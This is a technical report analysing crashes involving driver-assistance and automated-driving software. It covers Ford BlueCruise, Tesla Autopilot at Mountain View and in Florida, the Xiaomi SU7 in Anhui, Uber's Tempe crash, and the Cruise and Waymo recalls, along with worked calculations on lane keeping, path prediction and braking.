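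NHTSA counted 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of incidents without a crash. These totals cover the 129,222 Mach-Es and other Ford and Lincoln models with ACC and lane centring, most of which require hands on the wheel. Ford put the whole group at about 2.5 million vehicles, so dividing the reports by the number of Mach-Es would greatly overstate the rate.

Only some of the crashes resemble those in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Besides those two, NHTSA identified four in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle, or another stationary object, in its lane. Two involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise, and two involved other models with the hands-on system. It makes sense that the hands-on models crashed in the same way, because both systems control speed through the same kind of ACC.

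In the reports without a crash, many drivers complained that ACC had not slowed for a stopped or slow vehicle, and that they avoided a collision only because they braked hard or the car's collision avoidance system stepped in. In those cases, a later safeguard made up for the exclusion in ACC. The complaints are allegations, and NHTSA does not state how many of the 2,004 reports follow this pattern.

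Ford's crash count is probably too low. US manufacturers must report certain crashes that happen with a Level 2 system in use, but only once they know about them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post in an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Its cars did not transmit data on airbag deployment. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford filed 35 such reports and Tesla filed 2,439. The NTSB doubts that differences between the systems can explain so large a gap, since most of Tesla's reports began with data sent by its cars.

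NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), sent to Ford in June 2025, extends the range of model years to 2025 and defines the alleged defect as a failure to avoid or mitigate a crash with a vehicle or object ahead. That definition does not require a broken part. On the cut-off, Ford has to explain every design decision that restricts braking according to speed or type of hazard, justify the thresholds, and list the alternatives it considered. Ford also has to explain how tail lights, ambient light, closing speed and the sideways position of the hazard affect detection, and report how many miles drivers have covered with the system on, which would make it possible to calculate a crash rate.

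NHTSA also wants to know how well drivers can respond when a situation exceeds the system's limits. If they usually can, Ford's cut-off is a limitation that the driver covers, as expected at Level 2, but if they usually cannot, it begins to look like a defect, even though the software works as Ford designed it. In early December 2026 the analysis still appeared to be open, with no recall or closing report from NHTSA.

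## Lane keeping and misread road layouts: the Mountain View crash

In both BlueCruise crashes, lane centring worked, holding each Ford in its lane until it reached the stopped vehicle. But lane centring can also cause a crash by steering the car out of its lane. On March 23, 2018, in Mountain View, California, a Tesla Model X under automatic steering left its lane on US Highway 101 and hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph, killing the driver. Tesla has since replaced the software, so the crash is poor evidence about cars on sale now. It is still useful for tracing a lane error from start to finish, because the car recorded its speed, steering and following distance every second.

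### From painted lines to a steering angle

Once a neural network has found the lane lines in the camera image, the software projects them onto the road surface using the camera's height and angle. Simple versions treat the road as flat, so a crest or a dip puts the lines in slightly wrong places. The software then fits a curve to each line, commonly of the form

y(x) = c₀ + c₁x + ½c₂x²,

where x is the distance ahead and y the sideways position of the line. The number c₀ is how far the line is to the side of the car, c₁ is the angle between the car and the line in radians, and c₂ is the line's curvature, which is 1/R in a bend of radius R. Averaging the curves of the left and right lines gives the middle of the lane, and this is the path. The controller steers enough to follow the path's curvature, then adds one correction for the car's offset from the path and another for its angle to it.

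Worn paint, rain, glare or traffic often hides a lane line. The software can then follow the remaining line, placing the path half of the previously measured lane width to the side of it. If both lines fade, it can follow the vehicle ahead. Autosteer, the steering half of Tesla's Autopilot, used both the lane markings and the vehicle directly in front, according to NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). When the data was too poor, the instrument panel showed a message that Autosteer was unavailable.

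These fallbacks work on ordinary stretches of road but are weakest where lanes divide, because the only visible lane line may belong to an exit and the vehicle ahead may be taking that exit.

### How much error a lane allows

A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If it points 1 degree away from the lane's direction at 30 m/s (67 mph), it moves sideways at 30 × sin 1° = 0.52 m/s and reaches the line in about 1.6 seconds. If the software instead misses a bend of radius R and drives straight on at speed v, the lane shifts sideways by d²/2R over a distance d, and the car reaches the line after a time of √(2 × 0.85 × R)/v.

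| Uncorrected error at 30 m/s | Time until a wheel reaches the line |
|---|---|
| Heading wrong by 0.5 degrees | 3.2 s |
| Heading wrong by 1 degree | 1.6 s |
| Heading wrong by 1 degree, car already 0.3 m off centre | 1.1 s |
| Heading wrong by 2 degrees | 0.8 s |
| Bend of 1,000 m radius taken as straight | 1.4 s |
| Bend of 500 m radius taken as straight | 1.0 s |

Drivers who have just looked back at the road need 1.5 to 2 seconds to respond to a hazard, so most of these errors would put the car on the line before they could respond.

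The table overstates the danger of brief errors. At 20 images a second, one bad image with a 1-degree error moves the car less than 3 centimetres. The controller also limits the effect of a steady error in the angle alone. As the car drifts, the measured offset c₀ grows, and the controller's correction for it increases until it balances the effect of the angle error. The car then runs off centre but often stays in its lane.

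This protection fails if the software has picked the wrong line, because the offset and the angle both come from the same false curve. The controller steers the car accurately onto that curve, so its measured error shrinks as the car leaves the real lane.

### The last seven seconds

The Tesla was in the second lane from the left, a carpool lane that continues along Highway 101. The carpool lane to its left exits to State Route 85. A solid white line separates the two lanes until 630 feet (192 metres) before the barrier, where the line splits in two. The paved wedge between the two lines, called a gore, is closed to traffic and is 17.5 feet (5.3 metres) wide where the barrier begins. The lines therefore diverge by only about 1.6 degrees, so a car needs to turn very little to follow the wrong one.

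The line on the right side of the gore, which marked the left edge of the Tesla's lane, had worn away in places along its first half. The left line, which bordered the exit lane, was easier to see.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Distance to the barrier's end | Gap to the vehicle ahead | Steering wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 64.2 mph | 199 m | 25.5 m | 1.6° left |
| 5.9 | 64.1 mph | 171 m | 25.0 m | 5.6° left |
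| 4.9 | 63.1 mph | 142 m | 24.5 m | 0.8° left |
| 3.9 | 61.9 mph | 114 m | None detected | 0.3° right |
| 2.9 | 62.4 mph | 86 m | None detected | 1.1° right |
| 1.9 | 65.3 mph | 58 m | None detected | 1.0° right |
| 0.9 | 68.4 mph | 28 m | None detected | 3.8° left |
| 0 | 70.8 mph | 0 m | No record | No record |

The car was following a sedan at the closest gap that Tesla's ACC allowed. Autosteer turned the wheel 5.6 degrees to the left 5.9 seconds before the crash, producing a sideways acceleration of 0.12 g (1.2 m/s²). At that rate, a car uses up 0.85 metres of sideways room in about 1.2 seconds. Two seconds after the steering input, the whole car was inside the gore. If the gore widened evenly, it was about 2.2 metres across at that point, just wide enough for the 2-metre-wide Model X.

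Once the car was in the gore, ACC had no vehicle ahead to follow. The driver had set the speed to 75 mph, so the car sped up from 61.9 to 70.8 mph, which added 31 percent to its kinetic energy. No forward collision warning sounded and AEB did not brake. The driver did not brake or steer either, although two orange cones stood along the gore's left edge and a plastic barricade lay on the ground ahead.

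Hard braking would have prevented the crash if it had begun within two seconds of the car being fully in the gore. At 1.9 seconds before impact, the car was 58 metres from the point of impact and needed about 53 metres to stop at 8 m/s².

For three seconds after the turn, the steering wheel stayed within about 1 degree of straight while the car drove down the middle of the gore. A car would behave this way if its software had mistaken the gore for a lane. Tesla's engineers surmised that Autosteer had briefly lost its prediction of the lane, had found a stronger line on the left of the gore, or both. The NTSB could not establish the exact reason. The sun was 6 degrees to the left of the camera's axis, and nobody knows how much its light affected the camera. However, investigators who drove the route several days later at a similar time of day could easily see the lines.

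The sedan ahead was a better guide to the lane than the painted lines. It was still 25 metres in front when Autosteer turned the Tesla left, and dashcam video from the opposite carriageway shows it continuing in the correct lane. If the software had given more weight to the sedan, the Tesla might have stayed in the lane too. But a sedan moving right relative to the Tesla's path looks much the same whether the sedan or the Tesla is changing lanes. To tell the two apart, the software would have had to compare the sedan's movement with the Tesla's own steering.

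### One lane error and three functions

The lane error put the car where none of its functions could work as designed. Lane centring is safe only if the lines it follows enclose a lane. On a road meant for driving, it is reasonable for ACC to accelerate when the lane ahead is empty. The space ahead of the Tesla was empty because it was no longer a lane, but ACC had no data to show this, so it accelerated and the car crashed at a higher speed.

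The lane error did not switch off Tesla's AEB, which would probably not have responded to the barrier even if the driver had steered there himself. Tesla designed FCW and AEB to respond to slow, stopped and decelerating vehicles ahead in the same lane. The barrier ended in a crash attenuator, which collapses to slow a car gradually and does not look like the back of a vehicle. NHTSA's tests at that time used only vehicle targets, at up to 45 mph. Responding only to vehicles is less of a problem while a car stays in its lane, where fixed barriers are rare, so AEB depends on the steering more than its separate design suggests.

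The three functions therefore did not back one another up in this crash. ACC and lane centring relied on the same wrong estimate of the lane's position, and AEB did not cover the kind of obstacle that this error led the car to hit.

The driver had apparently corrected the same error twice before, on February 27 and March 19. Both times, according to the car's records, Autosteer steered left and the driver, whose hands were on the wheel, corrected it within two seconds. The records have no GPS positions, so the NTSB inferred from his daily route that the car was near the gore. On March 19 he texted a friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning".

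Four days after that message, the car detected no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. A game was open in the foreground on the driver's phone, and the phone's data traffic was consistent with online play. The car could not detect this. It measured only the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, and at this speed, when following another vehicle, it allowed three minutes without any force before the first alert. It gave no alert in the final 15 minutes.

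### What the NTSB concluded

The probable cause first lists Autopilot steering the car into the gore "due to system limitations". It then lists the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely by the game, and overreliance on Autopilot. Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash. The two BlueCruise findings list the driver before the system, which fits the events, since the Fords failed to react to a hazard and the Tesla steered into one.

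The NTSB treated the damaged attenuator as a cause of the driver's death but not of the crash. Eleven days before the Tesla crash, a Toyota Prius had hit the same attenuator at more than 75 mph and crushed it, but the Prius driver survived. The California Highway Patrol did not report the damage to the state transport department, whose own workers noticed it on March 20. They put out cones and a barricade as a temporary measure and replaced the device three days after the Tesla crash. The NTSB compared the Prius data and crash tests with the Tesla's impact and concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived with a working attenuator. Whether a lane-keeping error injures or kills a driver can therefore depend on roadside equipment.

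This gore was also dangerous to people driving without automation. In the three years before the crash, vehicles struck the attenuator at least five times, once fatally, and another hit it two months afterwards. The agency does not say why those vehicles left the road, so it is unclear whether their drivers misread the same lines.

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA add common obstacles, such as traffic safety hardware, to its tests of collision avoidance. It also asked for standards for monitoring drivers in Level 2 cars, because force on the steering wheel is a poor measure of where a driver is looking.

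### Lane perception since 2018

The car last received new software at a service visit on March 12. Two days later, before the crash, Tesla released update 2018.10.4, with changes meant to improve recognition of poor and faded lane markings, slopes and tighter bends. Tesla tried 13 times to send it to the car, but the wireless connection failed every time. The NTSB does not know whether any of Tesla's later changes would have prevented the crash.

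A further update in June 2018 added an immediate alert for drivers with no hands on the wheel when the software detects an unusual lane line, or no valid line and no vehicle ahead. In Mountain View, the second condition could have been met from 3.9 seconds before impact. A driver who needed two seconds to respond would then have started braking with 1.9 seconds left, just in time. But the software would have given no alert if it had classified the gore as a normal lane.

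The same update also addressed obstacles that are not vehicles. The camera software marks out the drivable space ahead, and when the car approaches the end of that space, it sounds a chime up to 2.5 seconds in advance and brakes fully. Tesla described this mainly as a warning and a way to reduce impact severity, not as protection against every crash at highway speed. It addresses the weak point in the Mountain View sequence of events more directly than better line detection does, because the software does not have to recognise what the obstacle is.

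Since then, lane perception has moved away from fitting curves to the lines in a single image. Newer neural networks combine several cameras and successive images into a top-down map that includes where lanes split and merge, information that Autosteer lacked at the gore. Some systems also predict a drivable path directly and can steer on roads without markings. These systems don't depend on paint, but they can still choose the wrong path, and such a mistake may be harder to trace because there may be no separate lane-line estimate to inspect.

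### A lane closure in Anhui

The Xiaomi SU7 crash of March 29, 2025, involved a newer car and a road whose layout had changed. The car was on the Dezhou–Shangrao Expressway in Anhui, China, with Xiaomi's system for following a navigation route on the highway, Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), engaged. Roadworks had closed its side of the road, and barriers sent traffic across to the opposite side. The car hit a concrete barrier and caught fire, and all three people in it died.

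Zhu's *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead* gives a timeline based on data the company released three days after the crash. The driver engaged NOA at 22:27:17, at 116 km/h. The system gave a mild distraction alert a minute later and a warning to hold the wheel at 22:36:48. At 22:44:24 it warned of an obstacle ahead and began to slow. One second later the driver took over, turned the steering wheel 22 degrees to the left and pressed the brake pedal to 31 percent. At 22:44:26 the wheel was 1 degree to the right and the pedal at 38 percent. The car crashed between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28, at an estimated 97 km/h.

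At 116 km/h (32.2 m/s), a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 65 metres to stop. The warning came about 64 metres from the obstacle, according to 现代快报's *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), a Chinese newspaper report. If so, only full braking at the instant of the warning could have come close to preventing the crash. But a car also covers 64 metres in two seconds at 116 km/h, so the newspaper may have calculated the figure from the timeline. If the collision came four seconds after the warning, the car was roughly 120 metres away, and a driver who braked fully after one second could still have stopped. Xiaomi's times are rounded to whole seconds, so they are not precise enough to settle whether the driver had a real chance of avoiding the crash.

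Xiaomi's statement does not include what the software computed about the lane, so it is unclear whether the car was following old lines, a map, or neither. The SU7 Standard relied on cameras for NOA and lacked the lidar fitted to the more expensive versions (Gizmochina, 2025). Lidar measures the distance to a barrier directly, but nobody has shown that it would have changed the outcome. Unlike the Tesla in Mountain View, the SU7 did detect an obstacle, but it did so late, possibly too late for any response to help.

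AEB did not act. Xiaomi explained that the system does not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones, water-filled barriers, stones and animals, according to *小米SU7事故后* (2025), a report in Southern Metropolis Daily (南方都市报). Drivers meet these objects at roadworks. Seven years after Mountain View, a car could still steer itself towards roadside equipment that its emergency braking was not designed to recognise. By March 2026, the AEB in Xiaomi's new SU7 could detect water-filled barriers, cardboard boxes and tyres, and worked at up to 135 km/h, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

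Authorities in the city of Tongling set up an investigation team, but no official finding on the cause appears to be public.

### What Chinese regulators have required since

The earliest official response came within days, when highway signs in Anhui, Jiangsu and Zhejiang displayed instructions to switch off driving assistance before roadworks, according to the magazine 中国新闻周刊 (2025). The magazine also quoted an engineer at the carmaker SAIC-GM-Wuling, who said that maps already mark roadworks and that carmakers would feed this information into their systems in future.

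In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7 Standard cars for an over-the-air software update. According to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*, China's recall regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, found defects in how NOA recognised, warned of and handled certain extreme scenarios. It said the risk of collision rises if the driver does not intervene promptly. The regulator thus treated the system's limited ability as a defect, even though the driver was responsible for supervising the car. NHTSA has yet to decide a similar question about Ford.

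A mandatory national standard for Level 2 systems followed. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reports that the standard, GB 47955—2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will affect a large market, since 70 percent of new passenger cars in China have combined steering and speed assistance and more than 30 percent have NOA. The standard covers the systems' performance, data recording, driver interaction and user training, and it requires track tests, road tests and a review of the manufacturer's documents.

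The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's draft *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025) gives the clearest detailed rules, though the final text may differ. For navigation-assisted systems on highways, manufacturers must state how roadworks, lane width and weather limit the system, and which of these limits it can detect. The system must warn the driver before it exceeds its limits. If it has already exceeded them, it must tell the driver to take over at once and end its assistance in a controllable way.

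The draft also requires the system to detect and respond to road equipment and obstacles as well as other road users. It cites national standards for work-zone markings, crash barrels and plastic barriers, which suggests that such objects will appear on the test track. AEB must be on before the system will engage, a condition that BlueCruise did not impose. Above 10 km/h, the car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. If it cannot monitor the eyes, it must not leave its lane on its own.

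For misread layouts, the weakest part is the rule on limits that the system cannot detect, because the manufacturer only has to explain why those limits do not affect safe operation. The gore area in Mountain View was such a limit, since Autosteer gave no sign that it had left the road it was designed for. A warning rule has no effect until the software detects that something is wrong.

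## Path prediction errors: the Tempe pedestrian crash and two robotaxi recalls

An error in the car's predicted path can make ACC and AEB brake for a vehicle in the next lane or ignore the one in front, as well as affecting the steering. ACC and AEB also have to predict where other road users will be a few seconds later. Errors in these predictions contributed to the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and later led two robotaxi companies to recall their software.

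### How a small turning error grows with distance

A car with yaw rate r and speed v turns through r/v for every metre it travels, which is the curvature of its path. Over a distance x its heading changes by (r/v)x. The change builds up evenly, so the average change on the way is half of that, and the path moves sideways by

y = ½ (r/v) x².

If the measured yaw rate is off by δr, the predicted path at distance x is off by

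e = ½ (δr/v) x².

The table gives this error for a yaw rate that is off by 0.5 degrees (0.0087 radians) per second, at 30 m/s (67 mph).

| Distance ahead | Sideways error of the predicted path |
|---|---|
| 25 m | 0.09 m |
| 50 m | 0.36 m |
| 100 m | 1.45 m |
| 111 m | 1.8 m, half of a 3.6-metre lane |
| 150 m | 3.3 m |

Beyond 111 metres, software that relies on this yaw rate alone assigns a car in the middle of its own lane to the next one. At 30 m/s, a yaw rate error of this size corresponds to a sideways acceleration of only 0.26 m/s², so a driver's ordinary steering corrections within the lane can cause it.

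*Integration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Full-Vehicle Level* (Bernsteiner, 2016) uses the same parabola and compares four ways to estimate curvature. Lateral acceleration works well at high speed and badly at low speed, and the steering angle does the opposite. Yaw rate is mediocre at both, which makes it the best compromise for a system that has to work at all speeds.

Because x = vt, the error can also be written as ½ δr·v·t², where t is how far ahead in time the software predicts the path. In the example above, the error is 1.2 metres after 3 seconds and 13 metres after 10. Bernsteiner tested several prediction methods on 445 kilometres of driving by twelve people in and around Graz, Austria, and compared the predicted paths with the ones they then drove. The methods hardly differed at 3 seconds, a typical horizon for FCW and AEB, but they did differ at 10 seconds, which matters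 for ACC. The best method at 10 seconds also predicted how the driver would steer.

### Losing the car ahead at the start of a bend

Yaw rate measures only how fast a car is turning now, so a path predicted from it misses an upcoming bend. Suppose two cars travel 60 metres apart in the same lane at 30 m/s towards a right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres. When the second car reaches the bend, its yaw rate is still zero, so its predicted path runs straight on. The first car is 60 metres into the bend and has moved 60²/(2 × 500) = 3.6 metres to the right, which is one lane width. The software places it in the next lane and drops it as a target. A car at the same distance in the lane to the left has also shifted 3.6 metres, so it now lies on the predicted path and becomes the target.

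If that car is faster, ACC speeds up towards the car it has just dropped. If it is slower, ACC brakes unnecessarily. On a left-hand bend, in countries that drive on the right, the wrong target is often a truck that the car is overtaking. The first car crosses the half-lane mark 42 metres into the bend, about 0.6 seconds before the second car gets there. The error is brief and ends once the second car's yaw rate has risen and the filter has caught up.

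Engineers have long known about this problem. According to *A Method for Radar-Based Target Tracking in Non-Uniform Road Condition* (2003), tracking based on yaw rate or steering angle works when both cars are on stretches of road with the same curvature but fails at curve entries and lane changes. Miyata, Nakagami and colleagues (2010), some of them engineers at Mazda, describe in *Improvement of Adaptive Cruise Control Performance* how the radar then fails to lock on to the car ahead and the following car accelerates. Their method recalculates each vehicle's offset from the path at every radar scan and corrects for sideslip, the small angle between where a car points and where it is moving. At 70 to 75 km/h this correction stays below 0.2 metres, so it can only refine a path that is already roughly right.

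A better remedy is information about the road ahead. *Driving Course Prediction Using Distance Sensor Data* (1999) predicts the car's course from the collective motion of the vehicles in front, which have already entered the bend. A single vehicle is a poor guide because it may be changing lane. A camera can measure the lane lines, but only as far ahead as it can detect them. *SD-RouteFusion* (2026) combines the navigation route with the camera image and the car's own motion to predict a path for planning and intervention systems. It warns that the route can be wrong when positioning is poor or maps are out of date, for instance at roadworks. The Xiaomi crash in Anhui happened at such a site.

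The rule for choosing a target also matters. Under the simplest rule, the system selects the nearest object inside the predicted path. If a wide truck in the next lane overlaps the path by a few centimetres and is nearer than the car straight ahead, the system selects the truck. A system that also considers each object's distance from the middle of the path makes this mistake less often.

Path errors on bends also affect AEB and FCW. A sign on the outside of a curve is directly ahead of a car that has not begun to turn, which is a common cause of false alerts. The Ford in Philadelphia was also on a bend, but its two seconds of data are not enough to tell whether a path error made the system place the stopped Elantra outside the Ford's lane.

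### What the software predicted in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, five days before the Mountain View crash, a Volvo XC90 with experimental self-driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. Unlike a driver-assistance system, the software did all the driving on routes that Uber had mapped, while an employee in the driver's seat supervised it.

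The car had a lidar, eight radars and cameras, and reported no faults. Street lamps lit the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres. The software then failed to predict her path.

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its track. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object of class "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as static. A pedestrian had a goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the software could predict a crossing from the person's observed speed, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path.

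The table combines the NTSB's timeline with approximate distances calculated from the car's recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 100 m | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the Volvo's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the left lane |
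| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Static, partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Most times it changed her classification, it treated her as a new object with no tracking history, so it had no speed for her and treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough to build a short history, the software still predicted that she would move along the lane instead of across it, because that was the goal it assigned to that class. The prediction stayed wrong for so long only because both faults were present.

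A much simpler method would have done better. Software that stored the woman's positions and extended them in a straight line could have predicted the collision almost 4 seconds ahead without classifying her. She had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 5.5 metres in that time, about the distance from the edge of that lane to the middle of the Volvo's lane.

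At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that the pedestrian would stay still, so it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the Volvo's path and the plan no longer worked.

The gap was foreseeable because Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

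### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a rate of change in deceleration, called jerk, above 5 m/s³. The jerk limit meant that the brakes took 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second so that it could check whether the hazard was real or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator at the start of that second. Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

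With 22 metres left at 43 mph, the car needed to brake at about 8.4 m/s² to stop in time, so the delay began. It ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The software was then designed to brake fully only if doing so would prevent the collision. Full braking could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The Volvo hit the woman at 39 mph.

The table estimates the impact speed if braking had begun 1.2 seconds before impact instead.

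| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| None beyond the gentle slowing for a turn ahead (actual) | 39 mph |
| 7 m/s², with the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | about 33 mph |
| 7 m/s², with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | about 22 mph |
| 0.92 g at once, the car's measured ability on that road | 0 (stops just short) |

Removing the one-second delay alone would have cut the impact speed by only about 6 mph, because the jerk limit was nearly as restrictive. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and let the car brake hard even when that could only make a collision less severe. The company reported no rise in false alarms, but its cars were by then driving at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence that they would not rise on 45 mph roads.

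The operator, who was the intended safeguard, was streaming a video on her phone and looked down from 6 seconds to 1 second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

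### What the Volvo's own braking might have done

The XC90 came with FCW and AEB that could respond to pedestrians and cyclists, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands.

Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, and AEB began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the 20 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

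These results are probably optimistic. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The results are also hard to reconcile with the system's stated limits. According to the NTSB, the system operates at up to 43 mph and can reduce speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. The Volvo was travelling at between 43 and 44 mph when AEB would have acted, so even a 30 mph reduction would have left it moving at more than 13 mph. However, an independent test supports the general conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with the same model and speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

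The warning could have helped less, because an operator who needed 2 seconds to respond after a long look away would have had half a second left to brake.

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber also ran a simulation that fed the sensor data from the crash into its September 2018 software. The new version recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross and began braking with more than 4 seconds left. By then the software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and allowed for people crossing anywhere. The simulation is a poor test of the first change, because software that correctly classifies a pedestrian so early has little need of it. It mostly shows that better classification and allowing for people crossing anywhere would have prevented this crash.

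### The Cruise bus and the towed pickup

Two later cases involved robotaxis on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. On March 23, 2023, a car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, drove into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), filed with NHTSA, the software had tracked both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out of a stop. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one. The software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and the rear would follow it. But the bus was slowing down, and the car began to brake too late. It hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication.

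Uber's software had discarded old measurements that were still useful, whereas Cruise's software gave an outdated estimate of the front of the bus more weight than current measurements of the back. After just 2 seconds of braking at 2 m/s², a bus is 4 metres nearer and 9 mph slower than it would be if its speed had stayed constant, as the prediction assumes.

Cruise introduced the fault in a software release on January 12, 2023. It updated all its cars two days after the crash, and its recall covered 300 of them. The company knew of no other collision with the same cause.

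On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight ahead in a centre turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's rearmost wheels were turned, so it travelled at an angle and stuck out into the lane on the right. A robotaxi from Waymo, which Alphabet owns, came up from behind in that lane and struck the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

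Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of the towed vehicle's motion but doesn't give the path the software predicted. A plausible explanation is that software expects a vehicle to move roughly where it points, or a trailer to follow the vehicle pulling it, and the pickup did neither. Waymo updated its 444 cars between December 20, 2023, and January 12, 2024.

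The second collision shows how every car with the same software can make the same mistake until the company updates it. When a human driver misjudges an odd-looking load, the next driver is unlikely to do the same.

### What carries over to ACC and AEB

Automated driving software controlled all four cars, so these cases are poor evidence of how often such errors occur in ordinary cars with ACC or AEB. Driver assistance systems usually predict less far ahead and use simpler methods. According to *BADAS* (2025), current forward collision warning systems typically combine radar and camera data with physics-based models that compute time to collision. Such a model does not need an estimate of what a pedestrian intends, and it would not have assigned the woman in Tempe a goal.

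ACC and AEB also depend on track history. If a tracker treats an object as new when its class changes, it loses the object's speed estimate and must wait for new measurements, just as it does after losing the object. The conflict behind Uber's one-second delay also applies to AEB, which needs confirmation before it brakes hard but has little time to get it. ACC faces Cruise's problem when following a long trailer or a bus, because it may measure only one part of the vehicle.

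For pedestrians, the short prediction horizon of AEB is an advantage. An error of 0.5 m/s in a person's estimated walking speed shifts the predicted position by 0.7 metres after 1.4 seconds, but by 2 metres, about the width of a car, after 4 seconds. Waiting makes it easier to tell who will step into the road, but leaves less distance to brake.

Researchers are trying to predict further ahead with fewer errors. *TrajFusionNet* (2025) predicts whether a pedestrian will cross, and *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025) covers both intention and path in less orderly traffic. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) examines unusually large errors as well as average accuracy. It argues that making large errors rarer could help warning and braking functions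 even if the average improves only modestly. The paper counts errors above 1 metre as large, but describes this threshold as a practical tolerance, not a proven boundary between safe and unsafe. It measures only prediction error, not braking or collisions.

The model's use of crossing zones could repeat a weakness seen in the Tempe crash. Knowing where people usually cross helps predict the paths of most pedestrians, but Uber's software assigned a crossing goal only to pedestrians near a crosswalk, and the woman its car hit was not near one. Such a model therefore needs separate tests on people who cross elsewhere, because good results at intersections could hide the same weakness.

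## Missed objects in camera-based systems: Tesla crashes from Williston to the 2026 visibility investigation

Tesla's software has sometimes failed to register an object at all, unlike Uber's software in Tempe, which detected the pedestrian but predicted her path wrongly. These failures had two different causes. In 2016 and 2019, Teslas drove into the sides of crossing trailers, which Tesla had not designed its software to treat as obstacles. In nine later crashes, glare, fog or dust had degraded the camera images, and the software warned the driver very late or not at all.

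### Two crossing trailers in Florida

On the afternoon of May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, with ACC and automatic steering on. A truck coming the other way turned left across its lanes. The car hit the side of the semitrailer and went underneath it, which tore off the car's roof and killed the driver. The NTSB found no record that the software had identified the truck as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. ACC had registered no vehicle ahead in the 95 seconds before the crash, so it held the car's speed. FCW and AEB were on, but neither activated.

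Nearly three years later, at 6:17 a.m. on March 1, 2019, a Tesla Model 3 crashed in almost the same way in Delray Beach, also in Florida. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), a truck slowed at a stop sign without stopping and crossed the highway at about 11 mph. The Tesla was travelling at 69 mph. Its driver had switched on ACC 12.3 seconds before impact and automatic steering 2.4 seconds later. FCW again gave no warning, AEB again did not brake, and the driver died.

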